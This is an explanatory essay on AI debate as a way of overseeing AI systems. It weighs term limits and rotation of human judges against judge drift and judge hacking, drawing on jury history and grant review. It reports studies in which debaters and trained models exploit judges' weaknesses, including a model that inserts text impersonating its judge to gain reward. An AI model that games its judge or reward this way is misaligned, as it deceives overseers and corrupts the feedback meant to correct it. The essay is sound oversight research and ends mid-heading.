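# Rotating fresh human judges into AI debate pools, and the limits of that defence

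## How AI debate uses human judges and how their standards could shift

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge decides which won, and the training rewards the winner. Over many rounds the systems get better at whatever the judge rewards, which proponents hope will be honest and useful argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI.

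AI debate relies on human judges, whose standards can change over time. Someone who judges AI arguments for months may come to favour the kinds of argument that AI systems are good at making. One proposed safeguard is to rotate judges by limiting how long each person serves and continually bringing in new people. No one appears to have tested this in a long-running debate programme, so much of the evidence comes from related settings such as jury service and peer review. Whether rotation would help depends first on what goes wrong with a judge's standards.

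### The protocol

In the simplest version, two AI debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and training pushes each debater to raise its own chance of winning. One model can play both sides, much as Go programs have learned by self-play. After training, the system can skip the debate and just give its opening answer.

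Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument rather than every consideration for and against both places, but each debater had strong reason to attack the other's weakest point. If both debate well, the outcome of this line is evidence about the lines they left out.

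Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, to show how far debate might extend what a weak judge can decide. They treated the judge as a fast procedure, H, that reads a statement and returns true or false. Alone, the judge can settle only the questions that H(q) answers directly. If one AI supplies a supporting argument x, the judge can settle any question where some x makes H(q, x) true. If an opponent can then reply with y, there must be some x for which H(q, x, y) is true for every y. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every" condition. With enough turns, perfect players could lead a suitable judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes.

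They offered this as an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach that limit. The same H appears in every line, which matters for rotation because it means one judge applies one set of standards for the whole of training. If the people judging in the twelfth month reward different things from the people who judged in the first, the debaters are by then learning a different game.

The proposal also relies on an assumption about people, which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They said that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question, and early human trials at OpenAI give some reason for doubt. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), dishonest debaters in those trials could win through ambiguous wording, or through tangled arguments whose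 flaws were hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a revised protocol to deal with the tangled arguments, but nobody had tried it when AISI wrote its agenda.

Human judging is slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it score most of the debates. Even then, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, could not rule out that the work would take several million short interactions, or even ten times as many, and a workforce of anywhere from a few thousand people to tens of thousands. That is roughly a thousand interactions per person, so people would normally judge many times. The model also makes the judges' standards matter more, because it applies them to every debate it scores. Replacing the judges would not change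 its scoring until someone retrained it on the new judges' verdicts.

### Questions without an answer key

When the organisers of a debate already know the right answer, they can detect bad judging because the judges' accuracy falls. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, could check this in a study with 507 participants because they had chosen obscure scientific and technological developments for which they knew the right answers. Among people who read two copies of an AI model debate a question and then answered it themselves, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, likewise found debate more helpful than a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19.

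Nobody can check a debate's outcome against a known answer when the question is whether a city should protect an old district from flooding or help its residents move away. Part of the question is what people should care about. The rest is strategy, which is hard to judge because the consequences take decades to arrive and the city sees only those of the option it chose. Irving and Askell point out that where a source of truth exists, one could train on it directly and skip the debate. Without one, there is no way to measure whether the debate reached the right answer, so debate is most needed on the questions where its failures are hardest to see. Irving, Christiano and Amodei conceded that a reader could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a hidden picture and still doubt it for complex moral questions.

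Irving and Askell consider defining alignment with human values by the answers people would give if they had their biases pointed out to them, access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. On that view, a judge *ought* to change her mind sometimes. If her values look different after a year of debates, the change might be growth or damage, and there is no accuracy score to distinguish the two.

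### Judge hacking and judge drift

Suppose a woman judging the flood question has always been too impressed by precise figures. The debaters find that "41.7 per cent" persuades her more than "about two-fifths", whether or not it is accurate, and start adding decimals to all their figures. Exploiting a judge's errors or biases to win is called *judge hacking*, and here it happens without any change in the judge's standards.

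Suppose a judge starts out giving real weight to the residents' attachment to their streets. After several hundred debates in which the winning side put a price on everything, he dismisses any consideration without a price as mere sentiment, both in the next debate and at home. This is *judge drift*, a lasting change in a judge's values or standards caused by exposure to AI arguments. It could happen even if no debater ever fooled him. In the earlier notation, hacking searches for statements on which H gives the wrong answer, while drift changes H itself.

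Hacking of the judge appeared on a small scale in the first debate experiment. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and let it see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With pixels chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were somewhat scattered, but the liar's successful claims were mostly that the digit was an 8 or a 9, which suggests that a debater trying to win will find weaknesses in a judge that random selection mostly misses.

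Language models can also learn to get wrong answers past AI judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic problems, with a fixed AI judge supplying the reward and no opposing debater. The judges accepted more and more answers in all eleven set-ups where Wang logged acceptance. Average accuracy on unseen problems rose by at most four percentage points in any of the twelve set-ups, and in some it collapsed. One judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

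An opponent might help the judge by pointing out an arithmetic error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Their judge was also an AI, a small Gemini model that they froze throughout training, so the results are not direct findings about human judges. When a single stronger model trained against this judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern called reward hacking. The model began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.

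Adding a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, kept the judge's verdicts in line with the true answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The two-point gain in peak accuracy is modest. Staying near the peak matters more, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

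The protection depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer replies, the judge favoured length, and the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless someone restrains them, and they caution that value judgments may behave differently from mathematics. In a companion post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they expect AI judges to provide the rewards in future training, while people write the debate rules and audit the results. Rotation would then apply to the auditors.

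The judge in that experiment was frozen, so it could not drift, and every failure was hacking. Even so, during the run without a critic, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, purely because of what it was reading. Someone who saw the same change in a human judge might well conclude that the work had changed her. A fairer test would be to give her some debates from her first week, or give her current debates to someone else, and compare the verdicts.

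Drift is harder to catch in an experiment. Carro and colleagues had each participant judge a single debate, so that one debate could not contaminate the next. This suited their purpose, but it meant they could not observe changes that build up over months. Training may also push less hard towards drift than towards hacking. If a judge develops a taste for priced arguments, whichever side supplies them benefits, but in a zero-sum game a change that helps both debaters equally gives neither an advantage. Irving and colleagues similarly argued that, even if debaters can draw on past debates, they can do no better than play each one as a separate game. Drift would then be a by-product of exposure, and neither debater would gain by warning the judge about it.

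### What replacing judges can reach

If judges' standards drift with exposure to debates, replacing each judge after forty debates rather than four thousand limits the drift. Turnover also reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks. For example, a tactic might work on one person in twenty, but a standing panel of ten could by bad luck include three such people. The tactic would then succeed 30% of the time for as long as the panel sits. If new judges from the general population keep replacing the old ones, the success rate falls back towards 5%, and debaters have much less to gain from learning the tactic.

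Rotating judges helps less against a tactic that works on nearly everyone. AISI lists sources of error in human feedback that include idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, systematic cognitive biases and moral blind spots. A changing pool averages out idiosyncratic beliefs because they differ from person to person, but every new judge has limited attention.

Experiments with AI judges show how badly shared errors can weaken a panel. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates how often judges err together, on a scale where 0 means independently and 1 means always together. On one benchmark, panels built from a single Qwen3 model scored between 0.94 and 0.97. Panels that mixed model families still did worse than independent errors would predict. Carro and colleagues similarly found that when most members of a same-model panel shared a false belief, majority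 voting preserved the error, and going from three judges to seven did not help. People presumably differ from one another more than copies of a model do, so these numbers will not carry over to a human pool, but human panels have the same problem to the extent that their members share a weakness.

Only changes to the rules of the debate or better judging can fix weaknesses of that sort. The word limit on Kenton's critic is one such rule. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes another, which lets one debater overwrite a small fraction of the human answers that a debate relies on, so that in theory only an argument robust to that many errors can win.

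### Fresh judges, unexposed judges and the baseline

The *judging pool* is the set of people a programme can draw judges from at a given time. A *term limit* caps how long, or for how many debates, one person may judge, and *pool refresh* is the regular replacement of part of the pool with new people. An *experienced judge* has already judged many debates in the programme. Irving and colleagues suggested both majority votes among randomly chosen judges and practice as ways to correct biased judging. A short term limit is compatible with random selection but restricts how much practice each judge gets.

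A *fresh judge* is someone who has not yet judged a debate in the programme. An *unexposed judge* is someone whose views and standards have not been changed by AI-generated arguments from any source. A teacher who signs up tomorrow after two years of discussing politics with a chatbot is fresh, but the chatbot may well have changed her views or standards. The organisers can confirm from their own records that she is fresh, but they have no record of what she has read elsewhere or how it affected her. As AI-written arguments become more common in everyday life, fewer fresh judges may be unexposed.

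This matters most for the *baseline*, the judgments against which the organisers measure a change in the pool. Suppose experienced and fresh judges disagree about the flood debate. The experienced judges might have drifted in their standards, or they might have become better at the job. Agreement between the groups would be reassuring if the fresh judges were unexposed. But if chatbots had already taught them to dismiss whatever has no price, both groups would have moved the same way and the comparison would not reveal the shift.

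## The case for short terms and steady replacement

If we assume for now that new recruits arrive unexposed, the argument for rotating them is largely that it limits how many debates each judge hears. A judge cannot absorb the standards of debates she never hears. The main attraction of a term limit is that organisers can set it without knowing which arguments change people, or how. But the argument depends on drift building up slowly, which nobody has established for debate judges.

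### What a six-month term prevents

For example, a programme might keep a pool of 200 judges who each hear 20 debates a month. If they serve six-month terms with staggered start dates, about 33 are replaced every month. At any time, the average judge has heard 60 debates and none has heard more than 120. If the same 200 people served permanently, each would have heard 720 after three years.

Suppose a 100-point scale measures how readily a judge dismisses anything without a price, as the judge in the flood example does, and each debate moves her 0.05 points up that scale. The average shift is then 3 points in the rotating pool and 36 in the permanent one. It also stays at 3 points in the rotating pool but keeps growing in the permanent one. That stability may matter as much as the smaller shift, because debaters in the third year face nearly the same standards as those in the first.

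Steady replacement requires 400 recruits a year, and the extra money goes on finding and preparing them. The judging itself costs no more, because the pool hears 4,000 debates a month either way. Hannaford-Agor similarly notes in *A New Look at Term of Service* that shorter jury terms usually don't change the total paid in jurors' fees, because the same number of people report each day.

All this assumes that the hundredth debate moves a judge as much as the first. People may instead pick up a new standard quickly and then stop changing. Suppose a judge moves 3.6 points in each of her first ten debates and then stops, having shifted by the same 36 points. At 20 debates a month, she gets there in two weeks. About eleven in twelve of the rotating judges would already have passed that point, and the average shift across the pool would be 34 points. Recruiting 400 people a year would then prevent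 only two points of drift.

Shorter terms would do better, but the number of recruits climbs steeply:

| Arrangement | Debates already heard, on average | Recruits a year | Average shift, gradual drift | Average shift, all drift in first ten debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent pool, after three years | 720 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Six-month terms | 60 | 400 | 3 | 34 |
| Ten-debate terms | 4.5 | 4,800 | 0.2 | 16 |
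| One debate each | 0 | 48,000 | 0 | 0 |

Having each judge assess only one debate suited Carro and colleagues' experiment, but it would be much harder to do in a training programme. Even the cap of 120 debates per judge becomes expensive at the scale Irving and Askell considered, because ten million interactions would take more than 83,000 people.

Drift could also start late. If judges keep their own standards for 200 debates and only then begin to drift, a six-month term prevents all of it. The same rule could therefore prevent almost none of the drift or all of it, depending on how drift grows with the number of debates judged, which nobody has measured.

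### Newcomers as a comparison

Organisers can measure part of that curve with a rotating pool, because in any month it contains groups of judges who have heard roughly 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 debates. They could show the same debate to every group. If the verdicts change a little from each group to the next, drift is probably gradual. If the complete beginners differ from everyone else and the other groups agree, the change happened within roughly the first 20 debates. In a permanent pool whose judges started together, everyone has heard about the same number of debates. Its organisers could compare this year's verdicts with last year's, but the debaters will have changed too, so any difference might not come from the judges.

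A gap between experienced and new judges could still come from practice instead of drift. Comparing the two groups also does not require a term limit, since a programme could keep its permanent judges and hire fifty newcomers twice a year just for the test. This part of the case supports a steady supply of new people, which rotation is one way to provide.

Organisers can also learn from judges who are leaving. *Jury System Management*, a manual from the National Center for State Courts in the United States, reports that some trial judges will not hold exit interviews with jurors who may sit on another case. That concern does not arise if jurors serve only once. Debate organisers could show a departing judge which of her verdicts they thought mistaken and ask what had persuaded her. Doing that halfway through her service would change the standards they were trying to observe.

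### Keeping debaters from learning their judges

Rotation is also meant to hinder judge hacking that exploits particular judges' habits. In some American courts, according to *Jury System Management*, lawyers or private firms already keep records of how jurors behaved in earlier trials. The lawyers then use peremptory challenges, which let them reject a juror without giving a reason, to remove people they consider conviction-prone, acquittal-prone, too generous or too stingy. Such records are useless when each juror serves only once.

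A debater cannot reject its judge, but it could learn what works on her. A permanent judge gives it 720 verdicts to learn from in three years, while a judge on a six-month term gives it at most 120, and what it has learned about her loses its value when she leaves. This matters only if the debater can tell who is judging. The judge need not speak during the debate, so the organisers could hide her identity and assign her at random. That would remove most of the debater's opportunity to learn what works on a particular judge, without limiting anyone's term.

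Ancient Athens did roughly this. In the fifth century BC, a juror apparently secured a seat by arriving early. Bers and Lanni infer this in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* from Aristophanes' *Wasps*, a comedy about a man addicted to jury service. The hero boasts that powerful men wait for him at the court railings and beg, a joke that depends on litigants knowing which men to approach.

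By the fourth century the Athenians had made that much harder. *Civic Engagement and the Athenian Jury* (Lanni, 2026) describes how they drew a pool of 6,000 by lot each year, probably from male citizens aged thirty or over who had volunteered. On court days, members who wanted to serve handed in tickets with their names on them. One lottery decided who would sit, and another assigned them to courts. Each juror then received a staff in the colour of his court, so that others could tell if he entered a different one.

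Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, says these steps were meant to stop jurors from choosing their own court and to ensure that nobody could "collect the jurors of his choice" in one place. The presiding magistrates drew lots for their courts too, so that none would know in advance where he would sit. Even the man who hung up the tickets got the job by lot, because a permanent ticket-hanger "might tamper with the results." Bers and Lanni think the main purpose was probably to stop litigants from bribing or otherwise corrupting jurors.

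None of this kept the jurors fresh. Lanni cites an estimate that the courts needed 1,500 to 2,000 jurors on each of 175 to 225 days a year. That averages 44 to 75 days for each of the 6,000 men, and the annual draw did not in itself stop anyone from volunteering again. Their work was also unusually close to judging the flood question. Lanni argues that Athenian jurors often had to make moral judgments about public norms, whereas a modern jury mostly settles facts. Yet the reasons Aristotle gives for the lotteries all concern outside interference, and he does not mention how hearing so many speeches might affect a juror.

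Athenian juries were also large, usually with 201 or 501 members. Mirhady (2006), in *Aristotle and the Law Courts*, quotes Aristotle's view that a few people are more easily corrupted "by gain and by influence" than many. A single debate with one judge lacks this protection, but a large pool helps across debates. A tactic that works on 5% of people can work on a much larger share of a small standing panel, but in a pool of 200 drawn at random, that share would rarely exceed about 8%. Replacing those 200 people every six months would bring that share only slightly nearer to 5%.

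A large, anonymous and randomly assigned pool therefore prevents most of the tailoring that rotation could prevent. Rotation is still worth having as a second safeguard in case the debaters find some way to recognise their judges, but the stronger argument for it remains that it limits each judge's exposure.

### Why American courts shortened jury terms

American courts have cut individual service much further than Athens did. *Jury System Management* traces the long terms they once used to court calendars. A court scheduled its cases for a period of perhaps several months, called a term, and kept one group of citizens available for all of them. This arrangement had little to do with the quality of jurors' judgment. As the calendars filled up, the same people had to come back repeatedly, and courts began to divide the work among more people.

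The most drastic version is the "one day or one trial" system. People who are not picked for a jury are finished at the end of the day they report, and those who are picked are finished when their trial ends. Harris County, Texas, is usually credited with starting this in 1971. In a survey of nearly 1,400 state and local courts reported by Hannaford-Agor, about 35% used the system, covering 63% of the US population. California adopted it in 1999 and added a rule that nobody has to come to court more than once every 12 months, according to the Judicial Council of California's *History of the Jury Improvement Program*. In Massachusetts, most jurors now finish in one day and virtually all the others within three, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts.

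The federal limits are looser. Under section 1866(e) of title 28 of the U.S. Code, no court may require a person to spend more than thirty days in any two-year period on ordinary jury service, including days spent waiting for selection, unless a particular case needs longer. A court also may not require anyone to serve on more than one grand jury in that time, or on both kinds of jury. The section protects citizens from being made to serve too much, but on its face it does not stop a court from accepting a willing juror for longer. If a debate programme copied this wording, the most reluctant judges would leave while the keenest stayed and accumulated more exposure, so a term meant to limit drift has to end whether or not the judge wants to stay.

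Most of the reasons courts give for short terms are about sharing a burden. Hannaford-Agor puts citizens' convenience first, followed by a fairer distribution of the work and less disruption for employers. *Jury System Management* similarly lists lost income, uncertainty and time spent waiting. These are good reasons when attendance is compulsory, but they have no bearing on whether the thousandth AI argument changes a judge. A programme that pays volunteers well could address all these concerns while keeping the same judges for ten years.

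Wider participation is partly a matter of fairness, but it also affects verdicts because it changes who judges. Courts in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, compared juror questionnaires from before and after the courts replaced two-week terms with one day or one trial. White-collar workers rose from 34% of jurors to 51%, while blue-collar workers fell from 43% to 21%, closer to the make-up of that suburban county. The manual attributes the change largely to executives who no longer asked to be excused. People who can judge debates for six months may similarly differ from people who can spare an afternoon. If verdicts changed after a programme shortened its terms, the cause might be the new mix of recruits rather than a reduction in drift.

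Much less of the manual covers the reasons that also apply to debate. Jurors who return for a second case may bring parts of the first judge's instructions. Many lawyers and judges want "fresh" jurors, who are less likely to be confused by earlier instructions or testimony. Some people also believe that jurors become more willing to convict after sitting on many cases, though the manual's only direct evidence of an effect on verdicts came from one court. Mondaq's *What Is One Day/One Trial and Why It Should Be Standard for All Courts*, an openly partisan article, adds that fresh jurors are often less cynical.

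The manual also warns that jurors waiting for their next case may talk about the last one, which could prejudice people who were not there. Staggered terms are more vulnerable to this than one-trial service, since every newcomer joins a pool made up mostly of people who have been judging for months. If those people train her or chat with her between debates, she may learn their standards before she has read any AI arguments. Comparing her verdicts with theirs would then be a poor way to detect drift, and her short term would give less protection than the arithmetic suggests. Organisers would have to keep new judges apart from serving ones, at least until the newcomers had given their first verdicts.

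Courts that shortened their terms have had encouraging results on cost and disruption, but the results are weak evidence about bias. The federal court in Nevada moved from six-month terms to one trial or one day. Its evaluators found that verdicts were comparable, deliberations were shorter and hung juries were no more common, though they had too few trials for statistically significant findings. Comparable verdicts might mean that long service had never changed the jurors much, in which case there was no drift for the reform to prevent. When the manual was written, none of the hundreds of courts that had shortened their terms had gone back to longer ones.

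### Grand juries

Grand juries, which decide whether prosecutors may bring charges, still serve the long terms that trial juries once did. They sit for months and hear mainly from the prosecutor. Federal law limits grand jury service by the number of juries rather than the number of days, so a person can serve on one grand jury for much longer than the thirty-day cap on trial jury service would allow. If long service in front of the same advocate changes people, the change should appear sooner in grand jurors than in trial jurors.

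A debate judge hears both sides of every question, as a trial juror does, but both sides may come from one model or from two models that trained together. They can disagree about whether to build a flood wall while both treating the options' prices as the only thing worth discussing. On that point the judge, like a grand juror, hears one view for as long as she serves. Random assignment and a larger pool would not change what she hears, but a shorter term would at least reduce her exposure to it.

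## The case for keeping experienced judges

A term limit that stops a judge from absorbing the debaters' standards also stops her from getting better at the job. After 120 debates, she may have learned to ask for the context of a quotation, or to notice when a debater has quietly dropped a point. The programme then replaces her with someone who hasn't learned these skills. Meanwhile the debaters keep improving, so fast turnover leaves inexperienced judges assessing increasingly skilled systems. This argument assumes that practice makes judges better, which is an empirical question.

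### What there is to learn

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people at New York University debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. The two debaters in each match could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Twelve participants came from the university's debate team. Everyone both debated and judged, so the judges knew from experience how to defend a wrong answer.

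One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The first debater answered that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the second that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge at first leaned 70% towards the second answer, wrongly believing that the first debater had offered no evidence about arms. Over the next two rounds, the judge asked for a longer quotation and the context of each scene, and admitted the mistake. The first debater's evidence turned out to come later in the story, and the second debater had never contested it. The judge finished 99% sure of the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

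Judges in these debates chose the right answer 84% of the time, against 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending either answer. Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the mistakes, though there were only about two dozen. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. In a third of them, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Experience might help with all three problems, but requiring one more round would deal with early stopping even if every judge were a beginner. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and a judge who could not read the story had little chance of making up for the omission.

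Judges also need to learn how confident to be. In this study, a judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round she requested. A judge who says 99% loses almost nothing if she is right and 6.6 points if she is wrong. When the judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A judge with that record who always said 99% would lose 0.81 points per debate on average, compared with 0.53 if she said 88%. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, describes one goal of debate as a judge calibrated well enough to avoid serious mistakes.

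The judges had good conditions for learning to calibrate their confidence. They saw the correct answer after every debate, filled in a form about what had gone wrong and could follow their average score on a leaderboard. They were still overconfident when they gave their highest probabilities. Michael and colleagues also warn that judges may not get such feedback once an AI debate system is in use. On the flood question, nobody could show a judge that her 99% should have been 88%, and a thousand debates might only make her more confident.

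The proposed solution is to train judges on questions with known answers and then move them to harder ones. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the same research programme, Bowman (2023) described this plan and called it a big open question whether the skill would transfer. If it does, a programme loses the benefit of that training each time a judge leaves.

### Debaters that remember, judges who start again

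*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) describes a related imbalance in the legal system. *Repeat players*, such as insurance companies and prosecutors, are constantly in court, while *one-shotters*, such as a spouse in a divorce or someone injured in a car accident, rarely are. An insurer learns from each claim and prepares for the next. It has specialists and a reputation to bargain with, and it can accept losing one case if its approach works over hundreds. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. The injured person has a single case and cares mostly about winning it.

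In AI debate, both debaters are repeat players, because training carries lessons from earlier debates into later ones. A fresh judge is closer to a one-shotter, although she decides the case instead of bringing it. Suppose a debater misleads people by quoting half a sentence, and a judge needs ten debates to catch on. If each judge hears 20 debates a month, a permanent pool stops falling for the trick after two weeks. With six-month terms, each judge is vulnerable for 10 of her 120 debates. With ten-debate terms, the trick keeps working because each judge is replaced as soon as she has learned to spot it.

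The half-quotation may fool the six-month pool less often than one time in twelve. If start dates are staggered and the debaters cannot tell who is new, debaters who use the trick will face an experienced judge eleven times out of twelve. If those judges penalise it, training should teach the debaters to drop it, which protects the beginners too. If all 200 judges started on the same day instead, the debaters could benefit from the trick for two weeks in every six months.

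How much a term limit harms judging depends on whether judges become skilled before their standards drift. If they learn the common tricks within ten debates and drift over hundreds, a six-month term keeps most of the skill and prevents most of the drift. The same term is a poor choice if drift takes ten debates and skill takes hundreds, because it removes judges who have already drifted and are only starting to judge well.

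Galanter's account fits debate imperfectly. His one-shotters often have no comparable ally against a repeat player, whereas a debate judge hears from two repeat players, one of whom gains by exposing the half-quotation. If that debater explains the trick well, a new judge might not need experience of it. The New York University results suggest that a good explanation will not always be enough, because in more than a third of the mistakes the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

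One advantage on Galanter's list even favours rotation. Repeat players build informal relations with court officials, which they can do only because the officials stay. A permanent debate judge is in the same position. Hiding her identity from the debaters would solve only part of the problem, because a pool of permanent judges can develop shared habits that debaters can learn.

Galanter also thought that one-shotters could gain some of the repeat player's advantages by organising, as tenants do when they form a union. The union can keep what its members learned from earlier disputes, even if each tenant has only one. A debate programme could do the same for its judges by writing down what they learn. Michael and colleagues met regularly to review cases that had gone wrong, mostly ones involving a single adviser or an AI debater, and recorded the resulting advice. It included asking for the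 text around a quotation and not trusting a debater merely for engaging with the judge's questions. A new judge could read the list in a few minutes.

Other advice from the same sessions would go out of date. The AI debater was GPT-4, and judges learned to suspect it when it gave very few quotations or ones unrelated to its argument. A debater trained against judges who look for that sign would presumably start supplying better quotations for its false claims. An experienced judge who still relied on the sign might do worse than a beginner who had never heard of it. Experience helps most when it teaches judges ways of checking claims that keep working as the debaters change.

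### Selecting and training judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". They had in mind the superforecasters of Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. The superforecasters stayed accurate for years, so a six-month limit would have wasted much of their ability. But the project also found that brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy one to two years later, which suggests that some useful skills can be taught quickly. Unlike forecasters, however, judges of the flood question may never find out what happened.

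Irving and Askell also suggested that debate might amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Someone willing to correct a bias when a debater points it out would judge better after a debate, while someone who welcomes any argument for his bias would judge worse. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability, and replacing good judges with slightly weaker ones could make it fail. They called this only an intuition and added that the threshold might vary widely between questions.

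If few people are above the threshold, the programme needs to keep them. A reader of OpenAI's write-up of its 2019 debate experiments commented that a small set of people able to judge debates would be enough to make the method usable eventually. The experiments did not show this, and their results were discouraging about better judges as a remedy. Early free-form debates remained unreliable even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each, and the team concentrated on improving the rules.

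Michael and colleagues found some differences in ability among their judges. The two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that is luck. A judge with an 84% chance of being right each time would get 18 out of 18 debates right about 4% of the time, and the study had up to 19 judges who could have done this.

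Their statistical model separates lasting differences between judges from chance. It estimates that the typical judge of a human debate is about 86% accurate, with judges one standard deviation above and below at about 90% and 79%. For debates between AI models, the figures for judges one standard deviation above and below are roughly 90% and 60%, but they are based on only 87 debates. If the wider gap is real, choosing good judges matters more when the debaters are AIs.

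These differences are a reason to select judges carefully, but they support long terms only if good judges are scarce or improve with practice. A programme could instead screen many people and let those who pass serve briefly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate helped participants recruited through the online platform Prolific, who completed an average of only 8.8 debate tasks each. The study did not compare them with experienced judges, so it cannot show what longer service would have added.

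For future training, Michael and colleagues proposed hiring skilled judges without expert knowledge of the subject and giving them calibration training and continuous feedback. As in the original debate proposal, the verdicts would train an AI judge, and people would keep checking it as the debaters improved. Michael and colleagues also describe a problem with long service that is unrelated to drift. Judges should ideally know little about a topic, so that they have to rely on the debate, but they learn about it as they work. Moving experienced judges to new topics, rather than dismissing them, would help.

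Training also has limits. Bowman said the students had come in for several hours a week over several months and discussed at length how to judge carefully, yet they still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. He worried that people might have blind spots that persist however often someone corrects them. Where that is true, experienced judges have little advantage over new ones.

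As part of the UK AI Security Institute's work on debate, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* how a company might argue that an AI agent doing research inside the company was safe. Their argument assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. A developer would have to justify that assumption. They expect random errors to average out over training and are concerned only with systematic ones.

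On that reasoning, beginners who occasionally lose concentration do little harm, but beginners who all fall for the half-quotation could do a great deal. Drift in experienced judges would be a systematic error too. UK AISI adds that trained debaters might steer towards unusual questions on which people are often wrong. A judge's good record on ordinary test questions, whether from a screening exam or years of service, would then be a poor guide to how she will do in those debates.

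Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates and comparing the verdicts with known answers where these exist. They expect that establishing good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the argument, and they leave open the right number and type of judges. Their sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgments, so it does not cover the flood question, where a change in a judge's values matters most.

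### Long, staggered terms in grant review

Grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) combines long service with regular turnover. Panels of scientists called study sections score the applications. Standing members have usually served for four years with three meetings a year, or six years with two. Their terms overlap, so under four-year terms about a quarter of a panel changes each year, and newcomers sit beside people who already know the work. The overlap also gives a panel some continuity when applicants revise and resubmit a rejected proposal.

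NIH has also tried to avoid using the same reviewers too often, so that a small group does not gain too much influence over which research is funded. That would be a good reason for a limit even if no reviewer's standards ever changed. It also applies to debate, because a judge who decides thousands of debates strongly influences what the AI systems learn to value, however well she judges.

The four-year term is a poor guide for a debate programme because the number of cases a judge hears matters more than the years served. Both NIH schedules come to 12 meetings, though each meeting covers many applications. A debate judge who hears 20 cases a month would hear 960 in four years. With 200 judges on staggered four-year terms, the programme would need 50 recruits a year instead of 400, but the average judge would already have heard 480 debates. Under the gradual drift assumed earlier, the average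 shift would be 24 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 3 under six-month terms. Grant applicants also learn what panels like, but nobody trains them on thousands of verdicts a month, so a term that is safe for grant reviewers might be too long for debate judges.

Mixing newcomers with veterans is easier to borrow, and it lets veterans pass on skills that are hard to put in a handbook. NIH reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores before the panel meets. The same order would suit a debate pool, because organisers need a newcomer's first verdicts before the veterans influence her.

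## The case that unexposed judges will run out

Collecting new judges' first verdicts before they meet the experienced judges protects them from the veterans' habits, but not from the influence of what they read before applying. Programmes recruit from a public that reads AI-written text and talks to chatbots, some of which may be products of the same debate training. As these systems influence more people, fewer unexposed recruits remain to compare with experienced judges.

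Burtell and Woodside raised an early version of this worry in *Artificial Influence* (2023). They wrote that if most of society's persuasive power ends up in machines, "human beliefs may become highly correlated with those of machines." They were concerned with human control in general, but anyone who recruits judges from that society has the same problem.

### What the comparison measures

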